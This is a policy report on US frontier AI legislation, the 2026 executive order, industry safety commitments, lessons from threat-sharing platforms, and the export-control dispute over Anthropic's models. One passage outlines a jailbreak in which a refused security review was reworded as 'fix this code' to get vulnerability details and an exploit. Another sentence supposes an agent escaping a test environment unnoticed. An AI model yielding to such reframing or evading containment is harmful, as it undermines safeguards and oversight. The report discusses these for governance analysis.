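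The Senate draft is closer to CAISI's work. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes Thune as saying that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me". According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Klobuchar said the aim included requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. CAISI already does this kind of work with developers by agreement.

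However, the senators might have chosen Commerce even if CAISI had never tested a model, because Cruz's committee oversees the department and committees tend to give new powers to the departments they oversee. Reuters mentions the department's in-house safety researchers but reports no senator citing the testing agreements as a precedent. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, so it can show Congress that such tests are possible, which probably makes the plan more practical.

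The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell sponsors with senators from both parties, explicitly links CAISI to a bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill names CAISI and would authorize it in law to write guidance and develop benchmarks, but the bill's standards are voluntary. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's October principles go further and give the federal government a role in testing. People who see the forums as a trial stage for law would expect this shift from supporting a permanent voluntary body to supporting a larger federal role. But the summer's break-ins came in between and may explain the change better than anything CAISI did.

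| Proposal | Who would check models | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organizations with a government license | The commerce secretary, by emergency order, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, and Trahan is rewriting it |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Government auditors | The government, possibly through the federal courts | Drafted by mid-October, with no sign of formal introduction |
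| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and paid by developers | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | With lawmakers since October |

None of these proposals is law, and their sponsors have repeatedly been too optimistic about timing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the Senate bill might appear as early as the following week. It was still a draft in mid-October, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. In November, Cruz was hoping for agreement in the next Congress. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats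 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original would have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

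President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests that he would veto a bill. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the votes in each house. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they could need as many as 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes.

### The two halves of the June executive order

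The executive order of 2 June 2026 covers both practical security work and government review of new models, and both are voluntary for companies. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Trump had backed away in May from an expected version because of concerns about regulation.

The first half created the clearinghouse. The Federal Register text gave officials 30 days to form it, and Gold Eagle opened 12 days late. Its results are still hard to see.

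The second half created a procedure for review before release. A developer can ask whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of what the model can do in a cyberattack. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose which partners receive early access. For example, they could let a power company use the model to find security holes in its own network before the model goes on sale.

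Officials finished this framework by the 1 August deadline but kept its contents secret, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House had arranged a meeting with industry to discuss it. It was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said, though, that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

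Secrecy limits what the review can contribute to law. A bill on dangerous models needs a threshold, and the NSA now has one that considers what models can do, not just how much computing went into them. But legislators cannot copy a classified threshold into a public bill, and outsiders cannot tell whether a bill's threshold resembles the NSA's. Officials may have good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but they could still publish a general description of the level of capability that matters.

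The bills also divide the work differently from the order. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the review framework, and the Commerce Department is only consulted. All three proposals in the table give Commerce the main role.

The order may have helped the case for legislation indirectly. It left reviews voluntary, but ten days after Trump signed it, the export restrictions led Anthropic to shut off two models until the beginning of July. CNN's Gold reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model, and that there were widespread calls from the industry for more consistent regulation. Developers can lose their best products through improvised orders, so they have something to gain from a statute that limits who may give such orders.

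Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department halt a model only with a judge's approval, and would bar every other federal agency from halting one. The June shutdown is an obvious explanation for these limits, but Anthropic may not have been the first to propose a role for judges. Reuters had reported by 11 September, five weeks before the draft became public, that senators were discussing one. Anthropic may have taken the idea from the Senate, or senators may have heard it from companies in private, and only the drafting records could settle which happened.

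### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking. Outside auditors and independent board committees are to check these controls. Duball found no means of enforcement and described the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

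People at the signing had different ideas about what comes next. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start." Trump praised the companies' self-policing and called the agreement morally binding, but he continued to oppose a law. In AP's view, the accord opened the door to future regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). By Trump's account, the accord replaces legislation for now, and his position matters more than Zuckerberg's because the president can veto a bill.

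The Joint Commitment would be easy to turn into law, however. US law already requires listed companies to maintain internal controls over their accounts, hire an outside auditor and have independent directors oversee the audit. The Joint Commitment applies much the same structure to AI safety. Because the FRONTIER Act had proposed compulsory outside audits two months before the companies signed, an audit requirement in a 2027 bill would not be enough to show that the Joint Commitment inspired it. A definition of internal controls copied from the Joint Commitment would show its influence, as would a sponsor who cites the first audits' findings.

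A promise can also gain some legal force without a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its customers, which could include claiming safety controls it does not have. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, but did not name the FTC.

The 2023 commitments were just as voluntary, but the administration at the time wanted to make parts of them mandatory and did so within months. The present administration does not want to do this.

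### OpenAI's October blueprint

OpenAI's October paper on democratic governance is openly meant to lead to legislation. The company's position had shifted since April, when its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out an action plan for spreading AI-powered defense, which OpenAI said drew on conversations with security experts, including some in the federal government. By October it wanted compulsory security duties for developers, hosts and users. According to Infocom, it also supports both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft.

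Both proposals predate the October paper, so it cannot explain anything they share with it. Trahan's rewrite and next year's bills will be a better test of the paper's influence. The recommendation to look for in them is the duty on hosts and users, because it is unusual and would spread responsibility beyond developers like OpenAI. The June discussion draft would have placed the lightest obligations on companies that only use other firms' AI tools.

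Even this recommendation overlaps with other proposals. Crowell & Moring lists a Senate bill that would make operators of AI agents, as well as developers, liable for hacking, and a House bill that would have NIST write standards for organizations that use agents. If Congress does put security duties on users, both OpenAI and the sponsors of those bills could say they had asked for them.

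## What older platforms in other sectors achieved

The AI platforms are too young for anyone to have audited them properly. Some platforms in other industries have records going back to the 1970s, and government auditors have examined a few of them repeatedly. The platforms' results vary widely. During one aviation program, the risk of dying on a US airliner fell by more than 80% over ten years. The federal threat feed that the Internet Governance Project cites as a failure cost about $1 million a month and lost most of its participants.

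### Industry sharing centers

US industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) after a 1998 presidential directive asked them to exchange information on threats to critical infrastructure. The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999 and has a reputation as the strongest. Banks, insurers and other firms pay dues that rise with their size, which fund analysts who collect members' reports and send out warnings. FS-ISAC has roughly 5,000 member firms in more than 70 countries.

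The best-known test of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing center, came in 2012 and 2013, when hackers whom the US government later linked to Iran flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. The hackers moved from bank to bank, so a bank hit one day could tell the others what to filter before the next. Most of the evidence that these warnings helped comes from the banks and FS-ISAC, and the attackers still took many sites offline for hours at a time.

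The two ISACs for American state and local governments relied on federal money. Both lost it during the first year of the second Trump administration, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. The larger one had offered free membership to over 18,000 public bodies, including small towns and school districts, but now charges for it. Towns with no security staff have the most use for its warnings but are among the least likely to pay.

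Money from members is more dependable. Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that industry and academic members lead the Space ISAC, founded in 2019, and provide most of its funding. Government agencies in several countries work with it under written agreements, so it could survive if one of them withdrew. Still, FS-ISAC succeeded partly because banks are rich and lose money directly when criminals break in, so they might have shared information well under almost any arrangement.

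Membership totals do not show how many members ever contribute anything. Auditors found that one government platform had two contributors in 2017.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to pass threat data between computers in real time. Most of the data is indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that spreads malicious software. A participant submits an indicator, CISA removes personal details and the sender's name, and everyone on the feed receives it. Their systems can then block the address. Taking part is free and voluntary.

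The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has reviewed the program every two years. The figures below come mainly from its 2025 audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The 2016 figure for indicators comes from its 2020 audit, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
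|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | nearly 0.18 million |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.73 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.41 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.58 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.04 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.89 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.81 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.05 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.28 million |

Nearly all of the increase in the last row came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the feed open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal feed. The yearly totals add the feeds together, so an indicator that goes to both counts twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The 2022 collapse was also due to one contributor, a federal agency that stopped sharing after supplying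 around 9 million indicators. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributed its departure to security concerns.

Most participants only received indicators. Two of 188 sent any to CISA in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018. Receiving indicators takes little effort, while contributing them takes staff time and mainly benefits others. Some federal agencies told CISA they did not want to spend resources preparing their data for outsiders, and others told it they had nothing unique to offer.

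The indicators were also hard to use. In the 2020 audit, 11 of the 17 participants who gave feedback said that they lacked the background needed to decide what to do. A hospital that receives an internet address without context does not know whether the address belongs to a gang that attacks hospitals or to a legitimate service that someone briefly hijacked. Blocking the address may cut off a service the hospital needs. Six of the 17 had to add information from other sources. DHS OIG had made the same complaint about quality in 2017, and DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress.

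Part of the explanation is that AIS had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018. Its manager had other duties and spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. CISA has since added a score that lets recipients filter out doubtful indicators, but they still have trouble finding the ones relevant to their own industry. They told CISA that this bothered them more than the volume of indicators.

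There is also some evidence in AIS's favor. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a review by Congress's auditors, notes that before the 2015 law behind AIS, companies and local governments had no readily available way to share cyber threat information. Five of the 17 participants in the 2020 audit called the program effective or helpful, and those interviewed for the 2025 audit found it useful. However, only 10 of the 135 participants approached for the 2025 audit replied, and those who had stopped looking at the feed probably did not.

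AIS costs an average of $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. The cost per user is somewhat lower, because some participants are ISACs and security companies that can pass the data on. Officials said CISA had used information from other agencies to reduce threats, but their published answer describes no particular case. CISA was more candid about a separate service for classified indicators. It sent 2,315 of them to a few infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, because it had concluded that their successes did not justify their cost.

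### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA tried a different approach in August 2021, when it launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). Security staff from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Verizon would share information by talking directly to each other and to government analysts.

The first big test came four months later, on 10 December 2021, when news emerged of a flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program does. An attacker could take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. Developers had built Log4j into a vast number of products, and many companies did not know which of their products contained it. CISA quickly held a call with JCDC members, according to Federal News Network's *Officials say Log4j response proves out promise of new public-private partnership*. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories Archive* says that members then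 received signs of attack and intelligence on what attackers were doing.

FCW's *CISA's public-private cyber defense group helped speed Log4j mitigation, experts say* (2022) reports that experts told Congress in February 2022 that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) had sped up the response to the Log4j flaw, both at large companies and at organizations with little money. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company security experts, later reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. That fits the claim that the JCDC helped, though attackers may have had other reasons for holding back. One federal department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours dealing with Log4j, so recipients still had a lot of work to do even with faster warnings.

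After an emergency, a 
platform that responded well has to decide what to do until the next one. CISA's *JCDC Focused on Persistent Collaboration and Staying Ahead of Cyber Risk* (2023) argued that responding to immediate risks was "necessary but not sufficient" and that the JCDC should also plan for future ones. By then the JCDC had also published a toolkit for election officials. Planning is reasonable work for such a body, but it usually produces a document and takes staff away from responding to current attacks.

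In February 2024 some JCDC members told Politico anonymously that it was badly managed, slow to act on their tips and short of technical experts. The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* reports that CISA's advisory committee then consulted members and found that they wanted less policy and better coordination. The committee voted unanimously that daily work should center on "operational collaboration, active incidents and potential incidents". It also asked CISA to specify what a company had to do to join and remain in the JCDC, which had over 300 members. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the JCDC was reducing risk but admitted that the government had not always been responsive or added value.

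The JCDC's main work on AI was the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025. It drew on two exercises the JCDC ran in 2024, in which government and company staff, including people from AI developers, talked through an imaginary attack on an AI system. The playbook sets out what a company should include when it voluntarily reports an AI incident or flaw, and what CISA will do with the report. Although the playbook only prepared rules, it could have saved time in a real incident if CISA had kept enough staff to receive the reports.

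The Department of Homeland Security let a contract lapse in July 2025, and the number of one firm's contractors at the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) fell from over 100 to 10, people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Those contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and kept in contact with other agencies, and the JCDC had only a small federal staff to take over that work.

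It is unclear whether the JCDC ever recovered. By early 2026 CISA as a whole had lost about a third of its staff, and an industry source who used to meet regularly with its leaders told CyberScoop that they no longer replied. In November the White House said that CISA had added over 200 people and expected to hire more than 400 others, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The shortfall cited at a congressional hearing that month was nearly 1,000, so the agency would still be several hundred short. Gold Eagle depends partly on CISA, so it risks a similar decline.

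### Aviation

Aviation has the best record of any industry discussed here, and that record began with a failure to share a warning between airlines. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots about the near miss, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

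The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. So in 1976 NASA took over the program, with FAA funding, and named it the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA about near misses in their own words. Analysts who know aviation read the reports, phone the sender if something is unclear, remove the names, and alert whoever can fix the hazard. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

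NASA has received well over a million aviation safety reports, so people in the industry evidently trust it. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports have prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in complaints about one runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more conscientious about reporting. NASA warns against using the numbers to calculate how often a problem occurs.

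The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had a numerical target. After two airliner crashes killed 340 people in 1996, President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Gore. In February 1997 the commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, according to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007). CAST brought together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and others that year to work out how to meet the target. Its members study accident data, agree on which problems matter most and which measures would address them, and carry out those measures voluntarily. Decisions require consensus, and a presentation by CAST compares the cost of its plan with the expected reduction in risk.

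As a result, fatality risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, though SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* says that CAST reached that figure by 2007. The commission had asked for a reduction in the rate of fatal accidents, which is a slightly different measure. A crash that kills one passenger out of 100 counts fully toward that rate but adds very little to a passenger's risk of dying.

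It is harder to say how much of this CAST caused. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, which overlapped with CAST's work. For example, CAST's plan included equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which the FAA also made compulsory. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) provides some independent support for CAST's choice of problems. It reviewed the plan for Safer Skies, the FAA initiative with the same 80 percent goal, before the results could be known, and found that the initiative addressed the causes of over three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents in the previous decade.

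CAST then set a second target, to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. Few crashes were left to study by then, so it looked for signs of danger in routine flight data and voluntary reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 cases since October 2021 in which an airliner and a helicopter had come too close to each other there. Aviation shares information better than any other industry, yet the FAA had this data and had not moved the helicopter route.

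### The counter-terrorism hash database

Technology companies have shared warnings with their competitors before. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose main tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from an image or video. When one company finds a beheading video, it adds the hash, and the others can check new uploads against it without exchanging the video. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

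In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Users repeatedly uploaded the recording, often with small changes to get past the filters. Facebook said it added the hashes of over 800 distinct versions to the shared database, where other companies could use them to block those copies. This was a simple form of operational cooperation, but the 800 entries also show the weakness of hashes, since anyone who edits the video enough produces a new one.

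Critics have focused on why the companies set up the forum and who controls it. European governments had been threatening to legislate if the platforms did not remove terrorist material faster, and the companies could point to the database as a sign that they were acting. Legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that arrangements like this let a few large companies decide together what people may say online, without answering to anyone. Human rights groups complained that outsiders could not inspect the database. If a company wrongly added a war crimes video that activists had posted as evidence, the video might disappear from several sites at once, and nobody outside would know why.

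The forum became an independent non-profit, took on an advisory committee that included governments, and commissioned a review of its effects on human rights, but none of these changes gave outsiders routine access to the hashes. A forum can be both useful and politically convenient. If the founders hoped to avoid legislation, they failed in Europe, where a 2021 regulation requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

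### What carries over to AI

The older platforms that exchange simple data between machines are a poor model for most of what AI developers need to tell each other. They do suit account details and collections of jailbreaks, which a competitor can check automatically. But a jailbreak is easier to reword than a video is to re-edit, so a list of exact prompts goes out of date quickly.

Other information can't be put into a list. If an agent gets out of a test environment, another developer needs to know which tools it had, what task it was working on, how it reached the outside network and why no alarm went off. Explaining that takes a page or two of prose and an engineer who can answer questions. An AI forum would need analysts roughly like NASA's, who read accounts of near misses and phone the pilot. It would need far fewer of them because there are so few developers, but they would have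 to understand AI agents well enough to know what to ask.

David Imbordino of the National Security Agency wants government and industry to share what they can even when they are not very confident of it, because attackers now move so fast, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. But the experience of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) suggests that recipients will ignore a stream of uncertain warnings that lack context. A developer could address both concerns by sending a rough warning on the first day, marked as uncertain, and the full account once it has one.

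Members that never contribute are easier to notice in a small forum. In AIS, 243 of 252 participants could receive information in 2018 without sharing any, and nobody would have known which ones. In a forum of six companies, everyone will notice. The others may not be able to do much about it, though, because expelling one of the largest developers would also cut off a large share of the information. AIS lost most of its indicators when one agency stopped sharing, and a small AI forum will always be vulnerable to the same kind of loss.

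Small numbers also weaken anonymity, which both AIS and NASA use to protect people who share. When NASA removes a pilot's name, thousands of other pilots could have written the report. But if a forum circulates an anonymous account of an agent that used its tools in an unusual way, engineers at the other developers can probably guess whose agent it was. The developers will therefore have to trust each other with that knowledge.

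Rivalry discourages sharing more in AI than it did in aviation. Airlines compete on fares, but they gain little by keeping an airport hazard secret, because their own passengers land there too. A developer that warns competitors about its new model's hacking ability reveals how far ahead it is, and perhaps how it got there. Developers will therefore probably share jailbreaks and attackers' methods fairly freely but withhold information about capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's record fits this so far, since jailbreaks are the only kind of information it has specifically said its members exchanged.

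Contributors also need to hear what happened to their information. Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, said at the conference where Imbordino spoke that companies often got no feedback on what the government had used or how valuable it was, and that fixing this had been important in building trust. JCDC members had similar complaints about their tips. A developer that takes a commercial risk by sharing information has good reason to stop if it hears nothing back.

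CAST's most attractive feature, a public target with a deadline, will be the hardest to copy. Airliner crashes are public knowledge, so an airline cannot improve the figures by keeping quiet. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the developer may not notice for months, or ever. If an AI forum promised to cut thefts by 80 percent, it could appear to succeed because its members had become worse at detecting them.

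## Whether developers will share with a government that can restrict them

Pilots can describe their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to take away their licenses. AI developers in the United States have no equivalent. CAISI, which tests their models by agreement, is part of the Commerce Department, and in June 2026 the commerce secretary used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A developer that finds a weakness in its own model now has to consider whether reporting it could lead the government to restrict that model.

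### What the government ordered in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. By the night of 12 June, nobody outside the company could use either model.

The order was narrower than the ban or forced takedown that many accounts describe. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. Anthropic had to get a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Under the definition in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, citizens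 and lawful residents could have kept using both models.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone. The worldwide shutdown was therefore the practical result of the government's licensing requirement.

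Accounts of how the restrictions ended also differ. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. S&P Global (2026) describes the later outcome as a partial reversal, and cash.ch dates it to early July. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that the controls on both models "are withdrawn", and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the date as 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of American organizations, which may be why some people thought restrictions remained.

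### Why the order damaged trust

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the kind of finding that security platforms exist to pass on. According to CEPA, a think tank, the researchers took code with known flaws, added some of their own, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. It refused, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Fable 5 then listed flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

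Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who read the research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity".

If Anthropic's tests are right, the government restricted the company's model for something that competitors' models could also do. Other developers would then be unable to tell which of their findings were safe to report. Four members of the House, two from each party, raised this concern in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what standard Lutnick had applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first.

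A source at Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that officials phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

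It is also unclear how far this power extends. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees the model's weights. The government could reply that access lets outsiders copy a model through distillation, as Anthropic has warned. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, which the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

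Kessler's testimony gave developers another reason for caution. When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department was responsible for assessing models and cited CAISI. A developer that lets CAISI test a model may therefore be giving evidence to the department that can restrict it. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government, but this did not protect the company. Hersman, who wants a fusion center for AI threats, wrote in July that trust between the two sides was "running low" and blamed the government's "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" use of its power.

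### The government's reasons

Officials say they acted because Anthropic would not cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another motive, concern that China had gained access to Mythos. Kessler told Congress only that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

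The government lost trust too. An official said Anthropic's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged the relationship, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company replied that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The two sides may have disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic thought it was too minor to justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and officials may have taken that as a refusal to fix it.

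If the government's account is right, Anthropic lost its models because it turned down a request, and a developer that reports a flaw and promptly fixes it has much less to fear. But developers that cooperate can still face limits. Mayer Brown describes how another developer, evidently OpenAI, voluntarily showed its new models to the government in June and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. This delay was far milder than a shutdown, and the company expected a wider release within weeks.

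### An invented example of the incentives

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak in its own model and can report it to a government forum. In return, it would receive information worth $4 million, such as the methods of attackers targeting it. But there is a 5 percent chance that the government would respond by restricting the model, which would cost the developer $200 million in sales. The expected loss from restriction is $10 million, $6 million more than the information is worth, so the developer does not report the jailbreak.

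A safe harbor that cut the chance of a restriction to 1 percent would reduce the expected loss to $2 million. The developer could then expect a net gain of $2 million from sharing. With these figures, the developer gains from sharing whenever the chance of a restriction is below 2 percent.

A legal duty to report instead raises the cost of staying silent. If officials have a 20 percent chance of discovering a failure to report and fining the developer $40 million, staying silent costs $8 million on average. Sharing is now cheaper, because it still costs $6 million.

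| Arrangement | Sharing | Silence | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection and no duty | −$6 million | $0 | Silence |
| Safe harbor | +$2 million | $0 | Sharing |
| Reporting duty | −$6 million | −$8 million | Sharing |
| Safe harbor and reporting duty | +$2 million | −$8 million | Sharing |

The safe harbor and the duty both lead to a report once the developer finds the jailbreak, but a duty without a safe harbor gives the developer a reason not to look very hard. Under that duty, finding the jailbreak costs the developer $6 million even if it does everything right, whereas under a safe harbor finding it is worth $2 million.

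The example assumes that silence costs the developer nothing when there is no duty to report, but someone else may report the flaw, as happened to Anthropic. If that created a 3 percent chance of a restriction, silence would also have an expected cost of $6 million, and the developer would have no reason to prefer it. The example also leaves out the benefits to others. A warning that saves other companies $50 million is worth sending for society, but the developer counts only the $4 million it gets back. Finally, some restrictions are justified, so a safe harbor that makes them rarer could leave a dangerous model on the market.

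Real developers do not know the probabilities, and June is only one case. A company that could not survive losing $200 million would give that loss more weight than it has in the average. Sharing is also a matter of degree, since a lawyer can shorten a report until it satisfies the duty but helps nobody. The people who decide may care about preventing harm as well as money, which would make them more willing to share than the figures imply.

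### What US law protects

#### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the nearest thing the United States has to a general safe harbor. (It is often called CISA 2015 but is separate from the agency CISA.) According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies may share information for identifying and defending against cyber threats with each other and with the government, provided they remove personal details. In return, the law protects them from lawsuits and antitrust liability over the sharing. It also has safeguards on legal privilege and on how regulators use the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

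The law would probably not have helped Anthropic in June, because it protects a company only for information that company shares, and the government's information came from Amazon's research. Its coverage of AI is also uncertain, because Congress wrote it without mentioning AI. It clearly covers the internet address of an attacker's server, but it may not cover a warning that a developer's unreleased model has become good at hacking, because nobody has attacked anything yet. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group for companies, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new definitions for things like distillation attacks.

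Companies also cannot be sure that the law will be in force next month. It has had an unsettled year:

- It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it until 30 January 2026.
- It expired again for a few days. A funding law of 3 February extended it to 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, and made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry, as Brown, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*, explains.
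- A further stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

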